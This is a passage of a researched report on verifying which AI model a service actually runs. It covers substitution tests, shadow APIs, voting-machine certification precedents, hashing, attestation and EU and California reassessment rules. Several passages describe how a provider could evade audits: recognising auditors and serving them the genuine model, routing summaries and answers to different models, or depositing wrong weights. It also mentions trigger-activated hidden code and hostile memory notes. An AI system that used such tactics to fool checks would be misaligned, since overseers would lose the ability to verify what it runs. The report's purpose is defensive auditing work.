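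| Questions at the edge of knowledge | Text from the service and from the official API | Up to $0.67 per audit, plus up to about $2 per model to prepare the questions |
| Improbable answers | Text from the service and the stated model's weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor |

### When only some answers come from another model

A company can save money by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. If a share r of answers comes from a model with distribution R, then

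Q = (1 − r)P + rR, and so Q − P = r(R − P).

The difference the auditor is looking for shrinks in proportion to r, the fraction of answers that come from the substitute model. Random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/r². If 250 answers are enough to detect full substitution, detecting 10% substitution takes about 25,000. Cai and colleagues saw this effect when they replaced 20% of the original model's answers with answers from a quantized model. The MMD test detected the mixture about as often as it raised false alarms.

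The auditor needs far fewer answers if the substitute often produces ones that the stated model almost never does. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call these answers "tells". If a share q of the substitute's answers are tells, the chance of seeing at least one in n requests is

1 − (1 − rq)ⁿ.

When q is one half, about 60 requests give a 95% chance of catching a 10% substitution, compared with five for a full substitution. The number of requests needed now grows as 1/r instead of 1/r². But to keep the false alarm rate from exceeding 5%, an auditor who flags a service for a single tell in 60 requests must be sure that the stated model produces tells less than about once in 1,200 answers.

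Zhang and colleagues tell models apart by asking for random digits or coin flips, which each model produces with its own biases. For commercial models with clearly different biases, it typically took about 64 requests to distinguish a substitution rate of 5% from honest service, 32 requests for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. These counts are based on how well the test ranks dishonest services above honest ones. With a threshold fixed in advance, the test used 80 requests and caught a 30% substitution rate 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms. This excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs, many of them close relatives, because the test could not tell the two models apart well enough.

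The auditor can also estimate r from the share of answers that are tells. If that share is f for the service, a for the stated model and q for the substitute, then r is about (f − a)/(q − a). For example, if 12% of the service's answers are tells, compared with 2% of the stated model's and 50% of the substitute's, the service is substituting about 21% of its answers. The auditor must know which model is the substitute to know q.

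Models closely related to the claimed one are also the hardest to detect by looking for improbable answers. The next table gives detection rates, based on 200 requests with the provider's usual settings, for a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
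| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same model at two hosts, so a good result against a substitute at one host may not hold at another. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the 69% to 93% but did not help in the last row. Questions at the edge of knowledge are less sensitive to partial substitution. In simulations with two rounds of questions, they reached a 95% detection rate only when the reseller replaced 15% to 34% of requests with a budget model, or 22% to 55% with a model in the same class.

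### Measurements of unofficial services

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models without documenting how they obtain it. Many of their users live in countries where the developers do not sell access. The researchers found that 187 academic papers had used these services, and they tested three popular ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of questions on a medical benchmark correctly through Google's official API, but only about 37% through the three services. Harmfulness scores ranged from below the official model's to nearly twice as high, so a safety study that used a shadow API may have described a different model.

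Eleven of 24 endpoints also failed an identity check, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's. The check used LLMmap, a program that recognises models by their answers to a fixed set of questions. When Fang and colleagues tried LLMmap on 16 honest endpoints, it wrongly rejected five. The two teams set up the program differently, but at that rate seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints would fail, so the 11 failures are weak evidence by themselves. The medical result is much harder to explain innocently, because the drop is about 47 points, while changing the serving software moved scores by at most 16.6 points in the main experiments by Pape and colleagues.

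Fang's team audited 42 endpoints on eleven resale platforms with its own method and flagged 12. On the six platforms it reports in detail, it flagged seven of 28 endpoints, two of them close to the threshold. Ten of the 12 flagged endpoints were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit, and none as GPT-5.4. On the seven platforms that offered the Claude models at both a low and a higher price, Opus failed on five at the low price and on one at the higher price. This pattern fits cost-cutting better than random error, but a platform might also buy its cheap service from a supplier that uses different settings.

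### What a mismatch proves

A service is flagged when its answers differ from the reference, but the test cannot show why they differ or whether anyone meant to deceive. The service may have substituted another model, or it may have quantized the right one, added a system prompt or changed its software. Sometimes the reference has changed instead. When Fang's team repeated its questions on official endpoints after six months, the share of changed answers from GLM-5, a Chinese model, had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An honest reseller still running the old version could then fail an audit against a new reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues therefore use the phrase "deceptive model claim" only when the answers match a specific other model, and even then they do not claim to know the operator's intent.

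A very sensitive test may flag nearly every service. When the random-number test compared the same open model at different hosting companies, it distinguished 14 of 15 pairs, and its developers attributed the differences to quantization and low-level software. If a test like this flags a service but the questions at the edge of knowledge do not, the service is more likely to have changed the model's configuration than to have substituted a different model.

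Even an accurate test produces many false accusations if substitution is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 services substitute models, and a test catches 80% of them with a 5% false alarm rate. On average, it will flag eight dishonest services and four or five honest ones. An auditor should repeat the test and ask the company about its configuration before accusing it.

A pass does not rule out substitution. If 300 answers contain no tells, the rule of three puts rq, the overall rate of tells, below about 1%. If half of a particular substitute's answers are tells, the service used that substitute for at most about 2% of requests. The 2% bound does not apply to a substitute that produces tells less often, or to later requests.

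All these tests assume that the service treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognised an audit could answer it with the advertised model, and the auditor would learn nothing about what other customers get. The provider can also refuse to return token probabilities. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software test was reliable against a determined provider, and favoured attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded.

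### Why a certifier is better placed than a customer

A customer of a closed model can usually compare a reseller only with the developer's official API. If the developer has updated the model since its safety tests, the reseller and the official API may match each other but both differ from the tested version. A certifier that keeps the tested checkpoint, as a laboratory keeps a reserve sample of a drug, can compare both with that version. The MMD test and questions at the edge of knowledge require only API access to a frozen copy. A certifier with the weights can also score improbable answers from a closed model, which customers cannot do.

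The certifier can also ask the developer which configurations customers will use, and list them in the certificate's scope. Mei's team had to guess, and allowed for up to 19 configurations. If a certificate permits only one precision, one system prompt and a narrow range of temperatures, the auditor can use a stricter threshold and detect smaller differences. Using an unlisted system prompt would then breach the certificate's terms, whatever the reason. The certifier can run the permitted configurations before release to measure how much they differ, and prepare questions that it does not publish.

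With the provider's help, a certifier can build a signal into the service. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose putting this signal in the short summaries of reasoning that some models show beside their answers. For each model, the auditor secretly selects part of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the summaries use those words more often. After release, the auditor needs only a published summary and the secret key to check the model. The auditor counts the selected words, subtracts the number expected for the claimed model and divides by the standard deviation. An unusually low score suggests a different model.

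The researchers reliably detected when summaries came from other model families or sizes, with few false alarms, though heavy rewriting of the summaries weakened the signal. But a provider could generate the summary with one model and the answer with another. The check would then confirm only the summary's source, even though the customer relies on the answer.

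## Identifying software by fingerprint, from voting machines to AI models

Anyone with a model's files can identify it without studying its answers. They compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a file changes, and compare it with the hash of the tested version. Election officials and gambling regulators already identify software this way. California had two disputes in the 2000s over voting machines that differed from the approved versions, and a software fingerprint would have settled only one of them.

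### Uncertified software in 17 California counties

California requires the Secretary of State to approve a voting system before counties use it. In autumn 2003, state officials were reviewing an upgraded touchscreen machine from Diebold Election Systems when company employees told them that unapproved software was already in use. At least one county had used such software in the recall election of 7 October, according to *Secretary of State Orders Audit of All Counties' Voting Systems* (Hoffman and Reiterman, 2003). Kevin Shelley, then Secretary of State, ordered an audit of all 58 counties.

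Auditors found uncertified software or firmware (the software built into a device) in all 17 California counties that used Diebold equipment. Someone who attended a state meeting in December 2003 described the finding in *Report on the use of uncertified software in California voting machines* (2003), posted to the Interesting People mailing list, and added that the software in three counties also lacked federal approval. A state staff report of April 2004 gives the same total. *Voting Machine Mess-up Du Jour* (2004), by VotersUnite, a group critical of electronic voting, reproduces parts of the staff report.

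Kingspan sold a new board on an old board's test. The staff report also describes the reverse, in which Diebold's machines ran an older version than the one being tested. After the discovery, the state let Diebold install certain firmware versions, and Diebold repeatedly assured officials that it was seeking federal approval for them. Less than a month before the March 2004 primary, officials learned that Diebold had told the federal testers to examine a newer version. The testers could not finish in time, so they approved the installed system for one election, with patches. Diebold later admitted that in its haste it had left the patches off at least 34 machines, which led to partial recounts.

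Another dispute concerned the devices that prepare voters' access cards. Federal standards exempted unaltered commercial software from testing, and Diebold's lawyers argued that the devices were unmodified commercial products that needed no approval. On the day the state received their letter, technicians were loading Diebold's own software onto the devices, according to an Oakland Tribune story summarised by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Comparing the devices' software with the manufacturer's standard files would have exposed the modification.

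On 30 April 2004 Shelley banned Diebold's TSx touchscreen system in four counties and decertified touchscreens in ten others until those counties added security measures (California Secretary of State, 2004). The remaining touchscreen counties had met the conditions by 24 August (California Secretary of State, *2004 news releases and advisories*, 2004). Shelley accused Diebold of fraud. The company had apologised for using unapproved software in Alameda County but said it had been "open and forthcoming" with officials (Los Angeles Times, *State Blocks Digital Voting*).

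Diebold settled the civil case for $2.6 million without admitting wrongdoing. The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *[Proposed] Stipulated Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, which both sides submitted to the court in 2004. Diebold would have to name the hardware model and the software and firmware versions in future contracts with California counties, and report in writing if it delivered something else. It would also have to give the state, on demand, its source code, build scripts and a working example of each voting machine. With these, officials could rebuild the software and keep a reference copy, but the order was to expire after the November 2006 election.

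The judgment also required Diebold to install version 1.18.19 of GEMS, its vote-counting program, in every California county that used its systems. That version later deleted votes in Humboldt County. Route Fifty's *Flaw in vote-tallying software silently deletes votes* (2009) reports that the company, by then called Premier, said that it had warned counties and urged them to upgrade, but that three had obtained state permission to keep the old version. Humboldt's chief election officer, who took the job in 2007, had not seen the company's e-mail explaining how to avoid the fault. Checking hashes would not have revealed the fault, because the county was using the version that the state allowed.

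### A changed machine under an approved name

Election Systems & Software (ES&S) sold five California counties 972 AutoMARK A200 machines, which mark paper ballots for voters. San Francisco bought 558 of them. The state had tested and approved the A100, and the counties believed that the A200 was identical. According to the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Bowen Reaches Lawsuit Settlement with ES&S* (2009), the A200 contained hardware changes that the state had never authorised. Secretary of State Debra Bowen sued in November 2007, and ES&S settled for $3.25 million in March 2009.

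State law prohibits changes to an approved system until the Secretary of State has been notified in writing and has decided whether the system needs another examination, according to a hearing notice quoted by Election Updates (2007). ES&S argued that its changes were minor and that it had reported them to a federal testing authority, which agreed. Bowen answered that the law "doesn't ask the manufacturer to decide" whether changes are small, according to a news report reproduced on the blog Calitics.

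ES&S made a decision that the law reserved for the state, though it may have been right about the machine. In December 2007 the California Secretary of State (2007) allowed Solano County to use the A200 in the next presidential primary, for that election only and under conditions. According to Hall's *SB 1376 passes CA legislature*, a law passed after the Diebold affair provided for fines of $10,000 per machine. For 972 machines that would have been $9.72 million, and ES&S paid about a third of that amount.

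A software hash would not have detected these hardware changes. If the A200 ran the A100's software, all 972 machines would have passed the hash check.

### From source code to the machine in use

In 2005 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported concerns that local voting software might differ from the certified version, by accident or on purpose. It cited California and Indiana, where officials had found uncertified software from two vendors. Election officials replied that nobody had ever proved a case of fraud through tampering with electronic voting systems.

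Certifiers can check in four steps that a machine runs the software they reviewed. The first step is a witnessed build, which American election officials call a trusted build. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the instructions the machine runs. If a laboratory reviews the source code but accepts the finished program from the vendor, the two may not match. The laboratory therefore compiles the reviewed code itself, or watches the vendor do it on a clean computer.

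The laboratory then stores a reference copy of the finished program and publishes its hash. Officials later compute the hash of the software on machines in use and compare it with the published one. Gambling regulators use a similar method. A test laboratory records the fingerprint of each approved game program, and an inspector on the casino floor reads the program from a machine and compares its fingerprint with the recorded one. The inspector should use separate equipment, because dishonest software could display the expected hash.

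As with cars, checking only a sample of machines can miss isolated errors. If 34 machines in a group of 1,000 lacked a patch, an official would have to check about 87 at random for a 95% chance of finding one. When a supplier delivers a voting system in Wisconsin, it must complete a certificate of compliance for each municipality and send a copy to the Wisconsin Elections Commission. These certificates cover every delivery, but their accuracy depends on the supplier.

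### A version record for an AI service

A useful version record for an AI service has to cover the whole deployed configuration. That includes the weights, the system prompt, the settings, the tools and what the model may do with each one, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into the units the model processes), the serving code and its software libraries, and the thresholds at which safeguard models block a request. The AutoMARK case is a reason to add the processor type, since different processors can round numbers differently.

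The operator hashes each file separately. It also writes the settings and permissions as text in a fixed order and hashes that text. The order is fixed because the same settings in another order would produce a different hash. The operator then hashes the complete list of hashes to get one fingerprint for the whole configuration.

A common hash function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters from a file of any size. Its result for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop at the end changes those characters to ef537f25. In the invented record below, an operator has removed one sentence from the system prompt of a medical information service. The hashes are also invented, and shortened to six characters.

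| Component | Tested service | Service in use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e09 | 7c1e09 |
| Tokenizer | b2450f | b2450f |
| System prompt | 18d3aa | e96f02 |
| Safeguard model and thresholds | 40cc71 | 40cc71 |
| Serving code | d90b36 | d90b36 |
| Settings, tools and processor type | 6a27e8 | 6a27e8 |
| Whole record | 5f80c7 | a31b6e |

A customer who sees only the last row knows that something has changed, but not what. With the full list, the customer can ask the operator about the system prompt and need not worry about the weights.

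Six characters would be too few for real use because they allow only about 17 million combinations. Someone could cheat by making trivial changes to a file until its hash happened to match. All 64 characters allow about 10⁷⁷ combinations, which makes such a search hopeless. A computer that processes a gigabyte per second can hash a terabyte of weights in only about 17 minutes.

The tester should compute the hashes from the files it tests, since a developer could otherwise provide one version for testing and the hash of another. An outside evaluator who reaches the model only through an API, as METR did in most of its 2026 evaluations, cannot do this. The record can also be incomplete. Celotex left the magnesium oxide boards out of its description of the test wall, and a developer could similarly leave out a filter that was running during a safety test.

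### Why a hash does not measure the change

Correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt changes its hash as completely as deleting every safety instruction. Quantization also changes the hash of the weights file, whether or not the model's answers get worse. Cai and colleagues measured how storing each number in eight bits affected five open models. On competition mathematics, the smaller of two Llama 3 models fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, while the larger scored 35.6% before and after. A customer could not have told from the changed hash alone which model had got worse.

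Comparing hashes is still a much better way to detect a change than comparing answers. The same researchers trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of original and quantized models, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Comparing hashes would have distinguished the files every time, but the person checking needs the file or a trustworthy report of its hash.

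Someone still has to decide whether a change matters. Wisconsin lets voting-machine makers submit trivial changes through a short procedure but requires a full application for material ones. In the earlier formula, a matching hash removes the part of D that comes from changed files, and a mismatch means estimating D or running a new test.

A match is also no evidence of the file's quality. GAO reported experts' warnings that ordinary testing can miss malicious code that runs only after a particular command. A witnessed build would compile that code with the rest, and the hash would still match on every machine.

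### Signed releases

A developer can sign a model's hash with a private cryptographic key, and anyone who downloads the weights can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. The person checking must have the right public key and trust the developer to keep the private key secret. Signing takes very little computation because the computer signs only the short hash.

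A dishonest developer could still sign two different files and give them to different customers as the official release. To prevent this, the developer can record each signed hash in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. A tester can add its own signed statement with the hash of the tested configuration and the results. Anyone who downloads the weights can then check that the test result applies to the file on their computer.

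Signatures work well for open-weight models that customers run themselves. They are less useful for a hosted service, because the host can store the signed file but use a different model to answer requests. With Reflection 70B, a signature could have confirmed which files Matt Shumer had uploaded, but not which model his company's private service was running.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation addresses that problem with a processor that reports what it has loaded. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key, and the processor creates a protected area of memory that even the service's operator cannot normally read or alter. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software can check the service in these steps:

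1. The customer's software sends a random number.
2. The processor signs a statement containing that number, the hashes of the software in the protected area, and a public key for an encrypted connection.
3. The customer's software checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the tester's record.
4. If everything matches, it sends the prompt over the encrypted connection, which ends inside the protected area.

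The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement, and the connection key prevents it from showing one server's statement while answering from another. The processor usually measures the software that starts first, and that software then hashes the weights and reports the result. Somebody therefore has to inspect the hashing software, which is easier if the operator publishes the source code.

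Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running the smaller Llama 3 model on one Nvidia H100 processor, with and without protection.

| Measurement | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Delay before first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second, in total | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
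| Tokens per second, in total | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

The last row matters most to a commercial provider, which handles many requests together and charges by the token. At that load, the provider would lose about 3% of its output. But the experiment used a model with eight billion weights on a single processor. A leading model runs on many processors, and the connections between them need protection too, so the loss in output may be different.

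With attestation, customers don't have to trust the provider to run the right model, but they must trust the processor manufacturer's design and keys. That is probably a good trade if the concern is a reseller cutting costs. It is less reassuring against someone who can physically tamper with the servers, since researchers have found ways around several kinds of secure hardware. The provider also has to own suitable processors and agree to offer attestation.

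Attestation also helps against a provider that recognises an auditor and sends only the auditor's prompts to the genuine model. If every customer's software checks every connection, the provider would have to show every customer a valid statement for the genuine model. The provider can still cheat customers this way if only auditors check.

### Proving a single answer

An auditor with a copy of the weights cannot reliably check which model a service is running by repeating a prompt and comparing the two answers word for word. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services offering two small open models, using the setting that makes a model always pick the most likely token. No answer exactly matched the one from their own copy, so even honest services would fail this test.

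A cryptographic proof instead covers the calculation itself. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a fingerprint that fixes their values without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's prompt. The customer needs neither the weights nor secure hardware, but must trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

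Checking can take much less work than calculating. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider says that matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, multiply to give C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker who has all three matrices can choose a random list of n numbers, r, and test whether

A(Br) = Cr.

Multiplying A and B the ordinary way takes n³ individual multiplications, while this test takes 3n². When n is 4,096, that is about 69 billion compared with 50 million. If the calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a prime number p, as a clock wraps around at 12, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, which is negligible when p is large.

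This simple test reveals too much about a closed model, because the checker has to see the weights. A zero-knowledge proof keeps them secret, but the provider must do extra calculation to produce it, an amount that Cai and colleagues describe as substantial for large language models. Proofs may suit occasional audits better than everyday service, since an auditor could choose a few past answers at random for the provider to prove.

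These proofs usually work with whole numbers, but models normally calculate with decimals, so the provider may have to convert the model first. The converted model is another version, so the tester should examine that one. As with attestation, a valid proof identifies the model that gave an answer but does not show that the answer is true or safe.

### Linking an audit to the running model

A hash can connect a test result to a service if both carry the same hash. In an attested audit, the evaluator loads the model and an automatic test into a protected area. The processor then signs a statement containing the hash of the model's configuration, the hash of the test and the score. Later, a customer's software gets a new statement from the running service and checks that the configuration hash matches.

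The developer and the evaluator do not have to show each other the model's weights or the test questions. The score is then tied to an identified configuration instead of a product name.

A developer could still test many variants, as on LMArena, and publish only the best result with a genuine statement. The evaluator can prevent this by entering every run in a public log. Attestation is also harder when experts talk to the model for hours and judge its answers themselves. The hardware can record the model and the conversation, but the experts still have to sign their own judgement.

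### Daily updates, several models and learning in use

If a service changes every working day and an outside evaluation takes ten working days, the result will describe a version ten updates old. Separate hashes for each component let a customer see, for example, that the system prompt has changed but the weights have not. The operator can repeat quick automatic tests after every update and link each result to the new record. It can also keep the previous version available for a while, so that a customer such as a hospital can finish checking the new one before switching.

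Many services send some requests to other models, as Claude Fable does with its fallback. The record must then include every model and the program that chooses between them, and the attestation for each answer should identify the model that produced it. Even so, the service's failure rate can rise without any hash changing. Suppose the main model fails on 0.1% of requests and the fallback on 4%. If the fallback receives 5% of requests, the overall failure rate is about 0.3%. If customers start asking different questions and the fallback's share rises to 20%, the overall rate reaches almost 0.9%. The tester should therefore report results for each model separately, and the operator should publish the share of requests each receives.

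Publishing a hash of a model's confidential weights reveals little about them, because nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Short texts are easier to guess, since an outsider who suspects that a setting has one of ten values can hash all ten and see which matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and giving that number only to the tester.

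A system that learns in use can change its weights after every batch of customer data, so the hash of its weights soon stops matching the tested one for legitimate reasons. The operator can record the starting weights, the learning program and the data, but rounding differences may prevent an auditor from reproducing the later weights. Saving and testing a copy at regular intervals is more practical, though it leaves the versions in between untested. If the system instead keeps its weights fixed and stores what it learns as notes, the hash still matches, but the notes can alter its behaviour. The tester would need to test the model with realistic notes, including some written by a hostile user.

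### Who should keep the tested weights

A hash can identify the tested weights only if somebody has kept a copy of them. Without a copy, an investigator can establish that a service has changed but cannot rerun the old version to find out how. Storing the weights is fairly easy, since a trillion weights at one byte each fill one terabyte. To run them, the investigator also needs the matching tokenizer and serving code, and compatible processors.

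The simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep the copy. FDA does not let sponsors that hire a laboratory store their own reserve drug samples, because a sponsor could swap them. For software, a hash removes most of this danger. If the tester recorded the hash during the test and the developer later produced different weights, the mismatch would show immediately. The developer could still delete the file, claim to have lost it, or refuse to run the tests an investigator wanted.

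An outside party that holds a copy of the old version can test it without the developer's permission and compare it with the running service. The proposed judgment in California's dispute with Diebold is a precedent, since it let the state demand working machines at the company's expense if the state gave adequate assurances about security. The law passed in 2004 also widened access to voting software held in escrow by an independent party.

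The main objection to keeping a copy of AI weights outside the developer is that it could be stolen. A stolen voting program is of limited use without an election to run it in, but AI weights are the main part of the product. A thief could run them without the developer's filters and monitoring, and nobody could recall the copies. If the developer and the outside holder each had an independent 1% chance per year of having the file stolen, the annual chance of at least one theft would be almost 2%, up from 1% with the developer alone. It would be higher still if the outside holder had weaker security. This is a serious reason not to give every certifier copies of the most dangerous models.

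Encryption can reduce the risk. The outside holder stores an encrypted copy, and the developer, the holder and a court or regulator each receive one of three key parts, any two of which can open it. A thief who breaks into the holder's computers gets only the encrypted file and one key part, which is not enough to read it. The developer cannot block an investigation alone, because the holder and the court or regulator can combine their parts. They can then load the weights into secure hardware at the developer's site, so that the readable file never leaves it. Before storing the encrypted copy, the tester should check that it opens and matches the recorded hash. Otherwise, a developer could deposit the wrong file and nobody would know until an investigator needed it.

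## 2024 to 2026: rules on when a changed AI system must be assessed again

A hash can show that an AI system has changed, but somebody still has to decide whether the earlier assessment holds. Under the European Union's AI Act, the company selling the system will usually decide, though lawmakers have postponed the relevant rules until at least December 2027. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can approve a range of changes in advance. California requires developers to publish a new report when they substantially modify a leading model, but lets them decide which modifications are substantial.

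### Who decides that a change matters

A rule that requires reassessment after every change takes almost no judgement to apply, because a new hash shows that the system has changed. But it is very expensive for a service that changes daily, and it delays repairs. When OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt to make the model less sycophantic, such a rule would have kept the faulty version in use until testing was complete. It would also give companies a reason to hold back small improvements and release them together.

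Most laws require reassessment only after significant changes. The developer normally decides which changes are significant because it learns of them first, but it also has a commercial interest in the decision. California sued ES&S after the company decided for itself that the changes to its voting machines were minor.

Even an honest developer can miss a large change in its system if it compares each update only with the one before. Suppose a company reassesses its system only when an update adds more than 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate, and it releases an update every month that adds 0.4 points. No single update crosses the threshold, but after a year the failure rate is 4.8 points above that of the assessed version. Comparing every update with the assessed version would have triggered a reassessment at the second update. Such small differences are also hard to measure. A tester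 needs about 11,600 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.4%.

A regulator can instead approve a range of changes in advance. The developer describes what it intends to change and which tests each new version must pass, and the regulator judges the plan once. This works badly if the plan is too broad or its tests miss an important fault. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for instance, would probably have been allowed under a plan that used OpenAI's launch tests.

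### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or identifies people from their faces. The provider, meaning the company that sells the system under its own name, must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it.

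The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definition of a substantial modification. It is a change made after the system goes on sale that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

It is unclear how the definition applies to a change whose effects nobody has measured. The definition requires that compliance be "affected", while the European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the preamble, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. On the broader reading, a provider that replaced a model would have to reassess the system before knowing whether anything had got worse. That seems more sensible, because the provider often cannot find out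 without repeating the tests.

A new assessment does not have to repeat every test. The AI Act borrows its concept of substantial modification from EU product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, points out that the Commission's guide to that law, the Blue Guide, does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a change does not affect. This may save little testing for a hiring tool with a new model, however, because the model influences nearly every answer, so accuracy and bias both need testing again.

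Planned changes are exempt in two ways. The definition excludes changes that were foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. The plain-language summary in the European Commission's *Article 43* at one point omits the words about learning, so a reader could conclude that this exemption covers every documented change. Providers of other systems have to rely on the definition, which does not specify how precisely a change must have been foreseen. Schnurr observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment.

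### When an outside body makes the decision

Providers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses on the Act's main list, including hiring, education and access to essential services. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers must use a notified body (a government-designated independent certifier) unless they have fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications.

If a notified body has certified the system, the provider must tell it about any intended change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or a supplement to the existing certificate. But the provider still decides which changes to report. Kingspan's contract with the British Board of Agrément also required it to report changes, and Kingspan did not tell the Board about its new foam.

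Notified bodies have some ways to discover an unreported change. The certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system, and the body carries out periodic audits and may run further tests during them. It can also ask for access to the trained model, but only after exhausting all other reasonable ways to check compliance. A hash on the certificate would make these audits much more useful, though the Act does not require one. Certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and at most four for biometric systems, which is long enough for a system that changes every week to go through more than 200 versions.

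### Where routine updates end

The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that they distinguish four kinds of change: to the model, to the surrounding system, to the safeguards, and to the people responsible for oversight. This would stop providers from treating a new system prompt or a weaker filter as minor because the weights are the same. Schnurr also recommends lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those in EU guidance on medical software.

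A list for individual systems can still miss how they affect each other. One of Schnurr's examples is a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the alarms on the ward. The first supplier retrains its model on newer patients, as its approved change plan allows, and the estimates become more accurate. But suppose the old model rated 20% of patients as high-risk and the new one rates 12%. The remaining 8% of patients now get looser alarm settings, although nobody has changed the alarm system or tested it with the new estimates. Neither supplier has necessarily made a substantial modification. Only the hospital sees both systems, and it may not know that anything has changed.

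Schnurr proposes that the authorities consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. The checks would cost money, as Schnurr acknowledges, but they would catch the company in the earlier example that adds 0.4 points a month.

It can also be unclear when a change takes effect. Companies often give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, which is called A/B testing. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate route for real-world testing, which requires a registered plan, official oversight and the consent of the people involved. Schnurr thinks an A/B test inside an existing product could count either as research or as deployment of the modified system. The second reading would be reasonable to, for example,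 a job applicant who is denied an interview because of the trial version.

### New dates and frozen designs

None of these duties yet applies to high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Lawmakers said the reason was delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

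The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

Systems already on sale when the rules for high-risk systems begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, at which point the provider must comply with all of the rules. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, if the provider lawfully sold at least one before the deadline.

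Lawmakers probably wanted to spare companies from redesigning products they had already sold. The grace period also gives a provider a reason to keep an old model after a better one becomes available, because replacing it would require a full assessment for the first time. A fixed "design" is harder to identify in an online service than in a machine, so providers and authorities are likely to disagree about which updates end the exemption.

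### Safety reports under the EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. According to the Omnibus's preamble, such codes have limited legal effect. Following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following a harmonised standard would.

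The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. A developer that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. The report must describe the versions that are or will be available, and how their risks and safeguards differ. Such a description would have helped readers of the o1 system card, though a list of released versions does not by itself show which version produced each test result.

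The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. More training, new tools or more computing power for each answer could be grounds, if they materially increase what the model can do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model. Each update includes a changelog with a version number and date.

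For its most capable models on the market, a developer must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the developer will release a more capable one within a month. The six-month rule offers some protection against gradual drift because it does not depend on the developer noticing a problem. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic probably would not require a new report between the six-month updates, because it changed the model's manner more than its dangerous abilities.

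### California and New York

No US federal law sets a general rule for reassessing changed frontier models, so states have written their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part.

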